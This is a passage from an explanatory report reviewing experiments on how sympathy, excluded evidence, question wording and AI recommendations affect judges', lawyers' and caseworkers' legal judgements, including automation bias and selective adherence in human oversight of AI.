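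Maroney also sets two of the six cases aside. In the debtor's case, someone who travels to nurse a mother may be more responsible with money than someone who goes on holiday, which could bear on whether the debtor knew the bill would never be paid. Wistrich and colleagues concede this point. In the pollution case, judges may favour local people without any emotion, simply to keep their jobs. More broadly, Maroney objects to framing the question as a choice between heart and head, because she thinks emotion sometimes has a proper part in working out what the law is.

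Supreme Court Justice William Brennan claimed as much for himself. He said empathy with people who might lose benefits by mistake led to his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which gave welfare recipients a right to a hearing before the state cut off their payments. But that rule applied to all recipients, likeable or not. In the visa case, the judges read the same words differently depending on whose case it was. That is hard to defend with Maroney's argument, since she says judges should notice and question their likes and dislikes.

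Her objection therefore narrows the finding without removing it. The experiments show that a quick liking or dislike can change how a trained lawyer reads a legal condition. In the earlier benefits example, the second reviewer made this mistake by relying on a shifty manner, and the fourth by relying on pity. The experiments do not show that judges should be cold, or that compassion makes them unreliable.

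### Evidence that a judge must ignore

Judges also have to disregard inadmissible information, such as evidence that the police obtained unlawfully or that invades a witness's privacy. A judge can keep such evidence from a jury, but when there is no jury, the same judge has to read it, exclude it and then decide the case as if it did not exist.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, found that judges struggle to ignore such information. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), a review of research on judges, describes one of the experiments. Trial judges in Arizona decided a hypothetical rape case in which the defendant said that the woman had consented. Of the half who read only the admissible evidence, 49 per cent convicted. The other half also read that the defence had offered testimony about the woman's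 sexual habits, which Arizona law excludes. Most of them correctly ruled it inadmissible, but the conviction rate was only 20 per cent.

Judges in the same set of experiments failed to ignore a confidential conversation between a lawyer and a client, an old criminal conviction, and figures from settlement talks. A 1994 experiment by Landsman and Rakos, described in Vidmar's *The Psychology of Trial Judging* (2011), suggests that legal training gives little protection against the influence of such information. Judges and laypeople considered the same product liability case. The excluded facts influenced both groups, and an instruction to disregard them helped neither.

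Being influenced by excluded evidence is a different weakness from liking or disliking a litigant, though it can be just as unfair to the person who loses. A judge may believe, rightly or wrongly, that the evidence helps show what happened, and it is difficult to stop believing something on instruction.

There were exceptions, such as when judges managed to ignore a confession that the police had obtained in breach of the right to a lawyer. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that in later experiments judges tended to disregard a confession if the police had behaved very badly, but relied on it if the crime was serious.

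The other exception concerns "probable cause", the ground that American police normally need for a search. Some judges had to decide beforehand whether the police had enough evidence to search. Others decided afterwards, knowing that the police had found something incriminating. Both groups made the same decisions, although one would expect the second to be more generous to the police. Rachlinski and Wistrich think this is because judges decide on probable cause by comparing the facts with the many earlier court decisions, rather than by estimating probabilities.

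### Sympathy against precedent

Deciding a case from a page of facts in a few minutes at a conference is not much like a judge's usual work. With more time and fuller materials, judges might use legal reasoning to correct their first impressions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, used a far more realistic design. They slightly changed a real war-crimes appeal from an international tribunal and gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide it. The written arguments focused mainly on one easily understood legal issue.

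The researchers gave some judges a precedent, meaning an earlier decision on a similar point, that supported the lower court's ruling, and gave others one that contradicted it. They also made the defendant more or less sympathetic through characteristics that had no legal bearing on the appeal. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn asked to predict the result expected the precedent to have the stronger effect.

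Instead, the precedent, admittedly a weak one, had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal arguments and policy, but Spamann and Klöhn found no mention of the defendant's characteristics. An agency that read only these reasons would have concluded that the judges based their decisions on the law.

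The same researchers later gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that, unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and were not swayed by sympathy. The language model GPT-4o did the same when Posner and Saran (2025) tested it on the case in *Judge AI*. So more legal experience did not bring more obedience to precedent. The judges may have given the precedent little weight because it was weak, but that would not explain why the defendant's character mattered to them.

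A second realistic experiment did not repeat the result. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a car accident. Some American courts decide this by a fairly rigid rule, typically that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others apply an open standard, under which they choose the law of the state with the most significant connection to the dispute. The researchers varied the legal answer, whether the judges had to apply a rule or a standard, and which party deserved sympathy. They had registered their plan in advance, so they could not pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

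They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and only weak evidence that the law did or that a rule constrained judges more than a standard. Judges who resist sympathy are therefore not necessarily following the law.

Both experiments are small. With 61 judges, about 30 would see each version of a party. If opinion is evenly divided, the gap between two groups of 30 has to reach roughly 25 percentage points before the usual statistical test can distinguish it from chance. An experiment of that size would probably have missed a gap as large as the 16 points in the visa case. With 31 judges the threshold is about 35 points, so the war-crimes experiment could have missed a considerable effect of precedent, and its estimate of the sympathy effect is very imprecise. Klerman and Spamann's result is a reason to doubt that sympathy has a large effect in every kind of case, but it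 doesn't show that sympathy has no effect.

### Political and cultural identity

The most favourable evidence about lawyers concerns the influence of cultural values rather than feelings. Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested whether people interpret statutes to suit their cultural values. They recruited 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges were no more neutral than anyone else in their personal views, and disagreed along cultural lines about climate change and the legalisation of marijuana.

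The participants then interpreted statutes. The public's readings followed their cultural values, but those of the judges and lawyers did not. The law students were only modestly less biased than the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience together produce a professional judgement that resists "identity-protective cognition", the habit of reading information to suit one's own group. They add that this resistance applies only to legal reasoning. The judges were as divided as everyone else on climate change.

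Records of real cases are less reassuring when the dispute is about politics. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a study of claims under the US Voting Rights Act, in which judges decide whether electoral district boundaries weaken the votes of minorities. Judges appointed by Democrats found violations more often than those appointed by Republicans. They report more mixed results for trial judges in general, though, and most of the research behind the claim that judges vote according to their politics concerns the highest courts.

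### Why the results differ

The papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Wistrich and colleagues found that judges leaned towards the father with the sick child. They also asked many of the judges about party affiliation, which made no significant difference in that case or the other five. Their results on political identity therefore agree with those of Kahan and colleagues.

Sympathy and identity plausibly affect judgment in different ways. Identity-protective cognition starts when an answer would embarrass or support one's own side. A dying accountant who smokes marijuana for pain does not represent a political side, and people of any politics can feel sorry for him. Judges may also be more alert to political bias than to a mild preference for one defendant over another, because newspapers and appeal courts look for political bias. Nobody has tested this directly by giving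 the same judges both kinds of case, so it remains a reasonable guess.

The clarity of the law probably matters as well. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, whom Wistrich and colleagues quote, argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would persuade a neutral observer. Liking can therefore decide a question when the law is doubtful and both answers have a respectable justification, but it usually can't when the law is clear.

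Judges seem better able to set their feelings aside when the law already contains an answer, or a close example, for the case at hand. Precise wording doesn't guarantee that. "Forging an identification card", the phrase in the Ohio version of the visa case, looks like a precise rule, but judges were divided over it because nobody had said whether a visa in a passport counts. "Probable cause" is about as open as legal language gets, yet judges applied it consistently, probably because earlier decisions had already dealt with so many similar situations. The one direct comparison of precise rules and open standards, Klerman and Spamann's, offers at best weak support for the claim that judges are less biased under precise rules.

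The locker case fits this reading. The search turned up a single marijuana joint in one version and a supply of heroin in the other, and the judges were more inclined to allow the evidence when it was heroin. The drugs had no bearing on the legal question, which was whether a ferry-terminal janitor did work so dangerous that his employer could test him at random. The judges had a vague standard and few comparable cases to guide them on that question.

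No one knows how often any of this changes a real decision. Rachlinski and Wistrich say that no study gives a usable estimate of the share of cases distorted by politics, prejudice or other errors. They also admit that researchers concentrate on judges' failings, which makes judges look worse than they are. Vidmar adds that a real trial includes much evidence and many arguments from both sides, so an influence that stands out in a one-page case description may have very little effect in court.

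### From judges to caseworkers and inspectors

None of these experiments tested benefits officers, tax inspectors or content moderators, and none showed the judges an AI output. Any conclusions they suggest about reviewers of AI output are inferences, and those inferences do not all agree.

Kahan and colleagues found that law students read statutes largely as their cultural values suggested, even after studying law for a while. This gives some cause for concern, because a caseworker with only a short induction course is likely to resemble the students or the public more than the judges. It matters most for subjects that divide people culturally, such as immigration or drugs. However, the students in the war-crimes experiment followed the precedent more closely than the judges did, so people with less training are not worse in every respect.

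A second concern is that caseworkers do different work from the judges in these experiments. Most of the experiments asked judges to interpret the law or apply it to undisputed facts. A caseworker mostly has to establish facts, such as whether two people live together, whether a claimant's explanation is true, or whether two photographs show the same face. Wistrich and colleagues believe that feelings affect findings of fact even more than readings of law, though they did not test this. An earlier experiment by Kahan, which they describe, makes the idea plausible. Members of the public watched a video of police breaking up a protest. Some thought the protesters opposed abortion, and others thought they supported gay rights. Although the video was the same, viewers tended to see violence when they disagreed with the cause and a peaceful protest when they agreed with it. An inspector who watches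 footage flagged by an AI system does something quite similar.

Caseworkers also face weaker checks than judges. Vidmar points out that precedent and the prospect of an appeal restrain judges. A claimant who has the energy may appeal if an officer wrongly confirms a flag, but an officer who wrongly clears someone out of pity will usually face no appeal, because the claimant has no reason to complain. Files also typically hold more than the legal test requires, such as a neighbour's accusation or a suspicion from years ago. If judges cannot forget evidence they have just excluded, a note telling a caseworker to ignore such material will probably not be enough.

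Experience alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In the visa case, newly appointed judges were as open to sympathy as experienced ones.

There are some grounds for optimism. The experiments contrasted a dying man with a violent teenager, while many benefit files contain little more than names, dates and amounts, which give a reader less to like or dislike. Of the judges studied, the 53 administrative law judges from New York City do the work most like agency decision-making. In the locker case, they admitted the evidence about equally often for marijuana and for heroin, at 52 and 50 per cent. But their version of the case was milder, with $4,000 worth of heroin. The researchers raised the amount to $15,000 for the other groups and added a list of contacts at a local high school, so the groups' results can't be fairly compared.

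Much agency work also involves questions with clear answers, such as whether a declaration met the 30-day limit in the earlier benefit scheme, and these leave little room for sympathy. But suppose the scheme also excused late declarations for "good cause". If two claimants offered the same excuse on day 40, an officer could accept it from the one she liked and reject it from the other, and each decision would look lawful in the file.

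## Does the wording of the question change what counts as a violation?

The judges in the visa case answered a question about the whole rule, namely whether the man had forged an identification document. An agency could instead ask its reviewers only for the facts, such as what the man altered and who had issued it, and let a colleague or a computer program apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) that the choice of question makes a difference in practice. Logically it should not, because if a rule bans large dogs and the dog is large, its owner has broken the rule whichever question the reviewer answered.

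### The same dog, with and without the rule

The researchers wrote four short fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. A dog broke the apartment rule, for example, if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. For each code, they selected 2,000 photographs or comments that arguably had at least one of the features.

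The researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group answered yes or no to each feature without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a violation whenever a participant had said yes at least once. Another group read the rule, decided whether the dog or the meal violated it, and marked which features justified their answer. Twenty people in each group judged each item.

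The group that saw only the features produced more violations under all four codes. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in that group for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. These averages understate the gap between the groups, because the group that knew the rule was stricter on some items and those differences offset the others. Regardless of which group was stricter, the average gap was about 10 points for an item of clothing or a comment, and about 20 points for a meal or a dog.

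Arithmetic could explain some of this. Someone who wrongly says yes to each of three features one time in ten will wrongly produce a violation 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³, if the mistakes are independent), while someone who judges the dog as a whole can make only one mistake. But in 11 cases out of 12, people who knew the rule were also less likely to report the features themselves. For example, they were less willing to call a dog large when the answer affected whether it could stay in the building.

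Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. People who know that a dress code is for an office might judge "high skin exposure" differently from people who imagine a party, so a third group judged the features after learning the setting. Their answers still differed from those of the group that judged violations. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated the code, made no significant difference. It also didn't matter whether people who knew the rule gave their verdict before or after they assessed the features.

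The two groups disagreed most on borderline items. For meals, their answers differed significantly on 38 per cent of all items, but on 63 per cent of the items where people who saw only the features disagreed among themselves.

### The benefit of the doubt

The researchers hypothesize that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations because a wrong finding may harm the dog's owner, whereas a wrong answer about the dog's size is only a wrong description.

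Decision theory can make this precise. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that a skirt counts as short. Let *A* be the harm of wrongly finding a violation and *B* the harm of missing one. Finding a violation has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*A*, and clearing the person has an expected harm of *pB*. Finding a violation therefore has the lower expected harm only if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). This threshold is one half if both mistakes are equally bad, and two thirds if a wrong accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation. In the second case, a reviewer who is 60 per cent sure would call the skirt short but find no violation, even though their view of the photograph is the same for both questions.

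In law, the standard of proof is supposed to set this threshold. A benefits officer who must decide whether a fact is more likely than not may not demand two-thirds certainty out of kindness. The fictional codes had no such standard, so participants could choose their own. Balagopalan and colleagues treat people's direct judgement of whether a rule was broken as the right answer for a machine to learn. That makes sense for a dress code that has no meaning beyond how people apply it, but is less convincing for a statute with its own standard of proof.

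Prejudice probably doesn't explain the gap, because the gap was widest for meals and dogs. The experiment therefore shows leniency in general, but not whether people are more lenient towards those they like.

The gap also appears in models trained on these answers. The researchers trained two models common at the time, the image classifier ResNet-50 and the small language model ALBERT, on one or the other set of answers. The models trained on factual answers wrongly reported violations more often, as measured against human judgements about the rule. Training on factual answers reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training answers. An agency that buys a classifier trained this way may receive flags on many borderline cases that its own staff would have let pass. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers disclose the questions they asked when collecting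 their training data.

### Moral blame and broken rules

Philosophers of law have long argued about a sign that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers a family car, but it is less clear whether it covers an ambulance on its way to an injured child. Struchiner and colleagues studied this puzzle in a 2020 experiment and found that people's judgments of whether someone had broken a rule correlated strongly with whether they thought the person deserved moral blame, though the rule's wording had more influence.

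A correlation doesn't show whether blame affects judgments of rule-breaking, since people may blame someone because he broke the rule. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) therefore varied how blameworthy the person was, in six experiments with almost 2,500 people. In one experiment, 168 students read about rules such as a city's ban on dogs in restaurants. A blind customer came in with a well-behaved guide dog. In one version the customer looked after the dog well, and in the other carried it in an uncomfortable case just after an operation. Cruelty is irrelevant to the ban, but across the four rules tested, students' average agreement that the person had broken the rule was 4.4 out of 7 when the person was blameworthy and 2.6 when not.

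The students may only have wanted to express disapproval, so a follow-up with 213 people let participants condemn the person separately. The gap in comparable cases shrank to 4.7 against 4.1 but did not disappear. Across all the cases in the follow-up, breaking the wording of the rule raised the average rating by about 1.9 points, while blame raised it by only about 0.3. Moral judgement therefore changes some verdicts, mostly where a rule's wording and purpose conflict, but it doesn't replace the rule.

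Taking account of a rule's purpose is often lawful, so a reviewer who looks beyond the wording may be applying the law correctly. Flanagan and colleagues describe an Australian who applied for Irish citizenship, which required one year's "continuous residence". The High Court thought even a day trip abroad would break the year. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading as "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of travel.

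But people seem to look for purposes they approve of. In another experiment, the same rule had either a good or a bad purpose. For example, a king introduced a speed limit either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Acting against a good purpose raised the violation rating by two points, but acting against a bad one made no significant difference, even though the king had intended it just as much.

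Participants also relied more on a rule's wording when they had more time. Some had to answer within four seconds, and others had to wait at least 15 seconds and explain their answer. When someone had broken the wording of a rule without defeating its purpose, 52 per cent of the hurried group found a violation, compared with 67 per cent of the slower group. When someone had defeated the purpose but kept to the wording, 43 per cent of the hurried group and 26 per cent of the slower group found one. The slower group could also reread the facts on the final screen, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reviewer with a long queue of flags is more like the hurried group.

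Wording the question so that reviewers adopt a different role may reduce some influences on their judgment. Pryor (2016), in *The Psychology of Legal Decision Making*, asked some lay people and law students to think "like a judge" about political controversies. They relied less on their own preferences than people who weren't given this instruction, but an irrelevant negative image swayed both groups equally. Similarly, real judges resisted the influence of political identity better than that of sympathy.

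### Offensive or illegal?

As in the Grok case, people who judge whether AI outputs break the law have to separate illegal content from content that is merely revolting. No study here tested chatbot output, but in several, people judged social media posts, which raise much the same legal questions.

Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, turned the EU's minimum rules on criminal hate speech into a short series of yes-or-no questions. In simplified form, a post is punishable if it incites hatred or violence against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. A call to shoot left-wing people incites violence but does not meet this test, because political opinion is not on the list (other criminal laws may still cover it). Of 425 German tweets that an earlier project had classed as abusive or insulting, only 0.9 per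 cent (about four) met the test.

The researchers first tried the method on 156 invented posts, because the German prosecutors who took part must open an investigation when they see a real punishable post. The prosecutors relied on their training alone and agreed closely with one another. Lay people who received only the text of the German statute agreed very little. Other lay people, who answered the separate questions instead, agreed more with one another and with the prosecutors.

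Legal education does not always produce such agreement. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with training in law or criminology whether each of 100 posts that crowd workers had labelled hateful could be prosecuted under Greek, Italian and British law. All three people said yes to only four posts under Greek law, nine under Italian law and eight under British law.

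Two of the experts saw no clear racial motive in the post "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". The third thought it prosecutable, given the political climate and the reference to the US–Mexico border wall. They disagreed about whether the legal question included this background, and nobody had told them whether it did. The German prosecutors, by contrast, worked in one office under one country's law, with settled court decisions on what incitement means.

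### How researchers measure agreement

Two people who both reject most posts will often agree by accident. Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for chance. For two people, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It equals 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

The Greek results show why correcting for chance matters. On average, any two experts agreed on 68 of the 100 posts, but they would have agreed on about 62 by chance because they answered "prosecutable" only about a quarter of the time. Their agreement therefore exceeded chance by only 6 posts out of a possible 38, which gives a kappa of about 0.15. Korre and colleagues report 0.19 because they calculated kappa for each pair using each expert's own rate of "prosecutable" answers.

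Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure, but it can handle more than two people and answers on a scale, where 1 against 5 counts as a worse disagreement than 4 against 5. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) reports that Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or about 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. Participants in the paper's experiment judged whether tweets were hate speech, with no reference to law, and their alphas were only 0.18 to 0.29. Showing them a definition did not consistently improve agreement, but it did make them more willing to ban a tweet, so reading a rule does not always make people more lenient.

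In *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), ten law students reached much higher agreement when they judged posts against legal definitions under a law professor's supervision. Agreement was similar in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), where legally trained people judged documents about AI systems.

| Study | Who judged | Question | Agreement |
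|---|---|---|---|
| Zufall and colleagues | Two lay people and a lawyer | Does the post target a protected group? | κ 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Zufall and colleagues | The same | Does it incite hatred or violence? | κ 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Zufall and colleagues | The same | Is it punishable, given those answers? | κ 0.33 to 0.43 |
| Korre and colleagues | Three experts | Is it prosecutable? | Average κ 0.19 (Greek law), 0.42 (Italian), 0.43 (British) |
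| *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* | Ten law students | Does it violate a legal definition? | α 0.62 |
| Marino and colleagues | Six legally trained people | How likely is compliance with the AI Act? | α 0.65 |

The studies used different posts, laws and statistics, so we can't use the table to rank the groups. But three of the rows come from the same exercise, by Zufall and colleagues, who attribute the low figure for "punishable" to people agreeing on the facts but disagreeing on the interpretation. That cannot be quite right, because the punishable label followed automatically from the other answers. The disagreement must already have been in those answers, and combining them made it worse. Most of it probably came from the question of whether a post incited hatred. The kappas for that question ranged from 0.00 to 0.39, compared with 0.56 to 0.74 on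 whether the post incited violence, so splitting up a legal test doesn't help much if one part is as vague as the whole test.

### Lawyers judging AI systems against the AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* comes closest to the work of an AI regulator. Marino and colleagues used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam supervision. Each excerpt concerned one article of the AI Act, including Article 14 on human oversight. Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers scored the excerpts, three to each excerpt, from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely to comply).

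Their alpha of 0.65 is just below Krippendorff's lower limit. Much of the disagreement comes from two people, one of whom leaned towards non-compliance by about 0.9 of a point and the other towards compliance by 0.6. Without them, alpha rises to 0.79. Both leanings were systematic, but it isn't clear from the figures whether they came from personal beliefs or from a different reading of the law. Either way, if a company's file went to whichever reviewer was free, the result would depend on which reviewer it got. One excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

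The law was also unsettled, because courts had not yet interpreted these articles and the technical standards were unfinished. The reviewers answered one broad question about each article, so the study does not show whether separate questions would have increased their agreement.

Ten language models, most of them released in 2025, scored the same excerpts. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human score on all but 7 of the 120. Others were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored compliance above the human median in 54 per cent of cases and below it in under 2 per cent. The older classifiers that learned from factual answers had been too strict. Wording affected the language models too. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient but matched the experts less well on every other measure.

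### Which question should an agency ask?

Asking about each condition separately, as the form that asks for dates does, reduces the influence of reviewers' feelings. But it may also lead reviewers to find breaches that a person applying the whole rule would not have found.

The size of that effect is hard to predict for real legal tests, because a legal breach usually requires several conditions together, whereas one feature was enough for a violation in the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues. Factual questions would probably still lead reviewers to find more breaches if they make people readier to accept each condition. Suppose a reviewer who thinks about the whole rule accepts each of three conditions 80 per cent of the time, and one who answers separate factual questions accepts each 90 per cent of the time. If the answers are independent, the rate of breaches rises from 51 to 73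 per cent. In an older jury study by Simon and Mahan, however, jurors who first estimated how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act were less likely to convict.

It also matters whether the person who answers the factual questions knows the rule. The extra violations came from people who never saw it. Among those who did, the order of the questions made no significant difference. A form that asks an officer about each condition before she decides may therefore lead to few extra findings of a breach, but she can still adjust the facts to suit the verdict she wants. An agency can guard against this better by giving the fact-finding to someone who doesn't know the consequences, though it should expect more borderline findings. These inferences are based on crowd workers' judgments of dogs and dresses, so an agency would need to try both methods on its own files.

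In the earlier benefit scheme, the choice matters more for "good cause" than for the 30-day limit. An officer can record as facts that the claimant was in hospital for a week and that her daughter could have sent the form, but someone must still decide whether that excuses the delay. For "good cause", the agency should therefore ask the legal question openly, state the standard of proof, and explain which reasons count.

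## What do experiments show when reviewers see an AI recommendation?

A caseworker who answers separate questions about a claim may already have seen the AI's recommendation. She might trust it too much (automation bias) or follow it only when it suits her beliefs (selective adherence). An agency needs to know which, because a reviewer with automation bias passes on the AI's errors, while one who adheres selectively adds errors of her own. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by giving people different advice about comparable cases.

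### Two AIs and 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. About a third had advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, about a third had advice from one that did not, and the rest had no AI advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

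The applicants were 528 real Italian and German residents whom the researchers had recruited a few months earlier. They had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They had also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back. The HR professionals earned money for each correct sum by one of the people they hired, and the bankers earned whatever one of their borrowers returned, so both groups stood to earn less if they chose badly.

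Both AIs were random forests, models that combine many decision trees. They learned from the 528 applicants which characteristics went with a result in the top 30 per cent. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers had first tried software that corrects a model's bias, but it did not work well enough for gender and nationality together, so they left both out. This is a limited kind of fairness, because income can partly stand in for gender where women earn less.

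The professionals saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. They also knew which AI they had. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told the others that the fair AI would keep them from discriminating.

Beforehand, each professional rated the importance of every characteristic from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (high) and named the type of applicant they favoured. The researchers multiplied the importance by −1 or +1 according to the direction of the preference. A banker who thought gender highly important and preferred men scored −3, and one who gave it low importance and preferred women scored +1. According to the team's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), only 17 per cent called gender irrelevant and only 10 per cent called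 nationality irrelevant. The questionnaire may have encouraged the others to treat these characteristics as relevant by listing gender beside education, but the proportion who did so is still high for people whose work involves choosing applicants.

### What the professionals did with the advice

The professionals mostly ignored the AI's recommendations. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

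Ignoring the AI's advice led to worse results. Bankers with the generic AI got back 110 points on average and would have got 120 by always following it. Human resources professionals hired people who solved 60 sums, while the people the AI chose solved 65. Professionals without an AI did no better than picking applicants at random. The AI's lead is probably exaggerated, because it was tested on the same 528 people whose results it was trained on.

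Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The generic AI still changed who got the jobs and loans, which even a small influence can do if it is always in the same direction.

Professionals of both sexes chose women more often than men when they worked alone. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, it turned into discrimination against women, according to the conference paper and the longer report's executive summary. The longer report's detailed analysis shows this reversal among male professionals, but its overall result is only that the disadvantage for men shrank with the generic AI.

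Without an AI, German professionals favoured German applicants, while Italian professionals treated both nationalities alike. The generic AI shifted choices against Italian applicants, especially among Italian professionals, who began to pass over their compatriots. The fair AI did not change the German professionals' preference for German applicants. It isn't clear why this bias remained when the other vanished, since the fair AI gave no grade for either characteristic.

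Gaudeul and colleagues also write that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, which would be selective adherence, but their own analysis gives this claim little support. Suppose that, in 100 pairs of one man and one woman, reviewers who prefer men choose the woman 45 times and reviewers who prefer women choose her 60 times, a gap of 15. An AI biased against women that influences everybody might lower these figures to 37 and 52, leaving the gap unchanged. If only the reviewers who prefer men accept its advice, the figures become 37 and 60, and the gap grows to 23. The researchers found that the gap was about the same with either AI as with none. The professionals' preferences and the AI's grades both affected the choices, but largely independently of each other.

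Gaudeul and colleagues report that how much the professionals said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they had followed it. Those with the generic AI rated it as fair as the others rated theirs, despite the warning. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

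The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the unit behind the study, suggests that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The evidence supports the weaker claim that oversight did not prevent it. The professionals probably reduced the effect of the generic AI's bias, because they rejected nearly half of its strongest recommendations and so could not have fully reproduced its preference for men. They were not targeting the bias, however, and rejected the fair AI's advice just as often.

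### Testing the two biases separately

Public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed three experiments in the Netherlands to test automation bias and selective adherence separately. In the first, ordinary citizens received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, as they should have if people trust machines too much.

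This is a strict test of whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert. Someone who gives too much weight to any official-looking score would follow both equally, so the experiment would record no automation bias.

The second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They showed this selective adherence whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert, so the use of an algorithm does not explain it.

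Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, but nobody tested the same civil servants before it. Their training might explain the result instead, or they might have guessed what the researchers were looking for and been careful.

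Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied a less suspect kind of prior belief, professional intuition. They showed 124 Dutch police officers up to three imaginary crimes (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and asked them to help close off the area. A mock AI system predicted escape routes and recommended one of two locations. Its recommendation either matched or contradicted what an officer's intuition would suggest. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched, but tended not to follow advice that contradicted it.

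Selten and colleagues point out that officers who rely on their own judgment can catch an AI's mistakes, but that a fair AI will not correct officers who are themselves mistaken. Whether it is lawful for an officer to follow intuition over the AI's advice depends on the belief behind it. An officer may lawfully reject a bad route based on knowledge of the local streets, but not based on a belief that people of a certain ethnicity commit burglaries. The experiment compared the advice with professional intuition, not with where a real burglar went, so it cannot show how often the officers were right to resist.

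Selten and colleagues also tested whether a short explanation of the advice would make officers trust it more, but it had no effect. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports similarly disappointing results for retired police officers and lay people who used a predictive policing system. Explanations that combined text and pictures increased the former officers' trust in the AI but did not improve their decisions.

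### Copying a biased AI

In a more recent American experiment, people followed a biased AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the other four were about equally qualified. Names and memberships of student and heritage associations indicated each man's race.

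The AI's recommendations were simulated. In some trials the AI recommended one candidate from each group, and in others it always recommended the two from the same group. The researchers also tested a moderate bias, taken from the rankings of three real language models, and the same bias reversed to favour the other group. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more white candidates than others.

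| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the AI whichever group it preferred, even when it contradicted the stereotype that white men hold the better jobs. This looks much more like deference than selective adherence. Even among participants who thought the recommendations were poor, the probability of choosing mostly white candidates for high-status jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI always favoured the other group.

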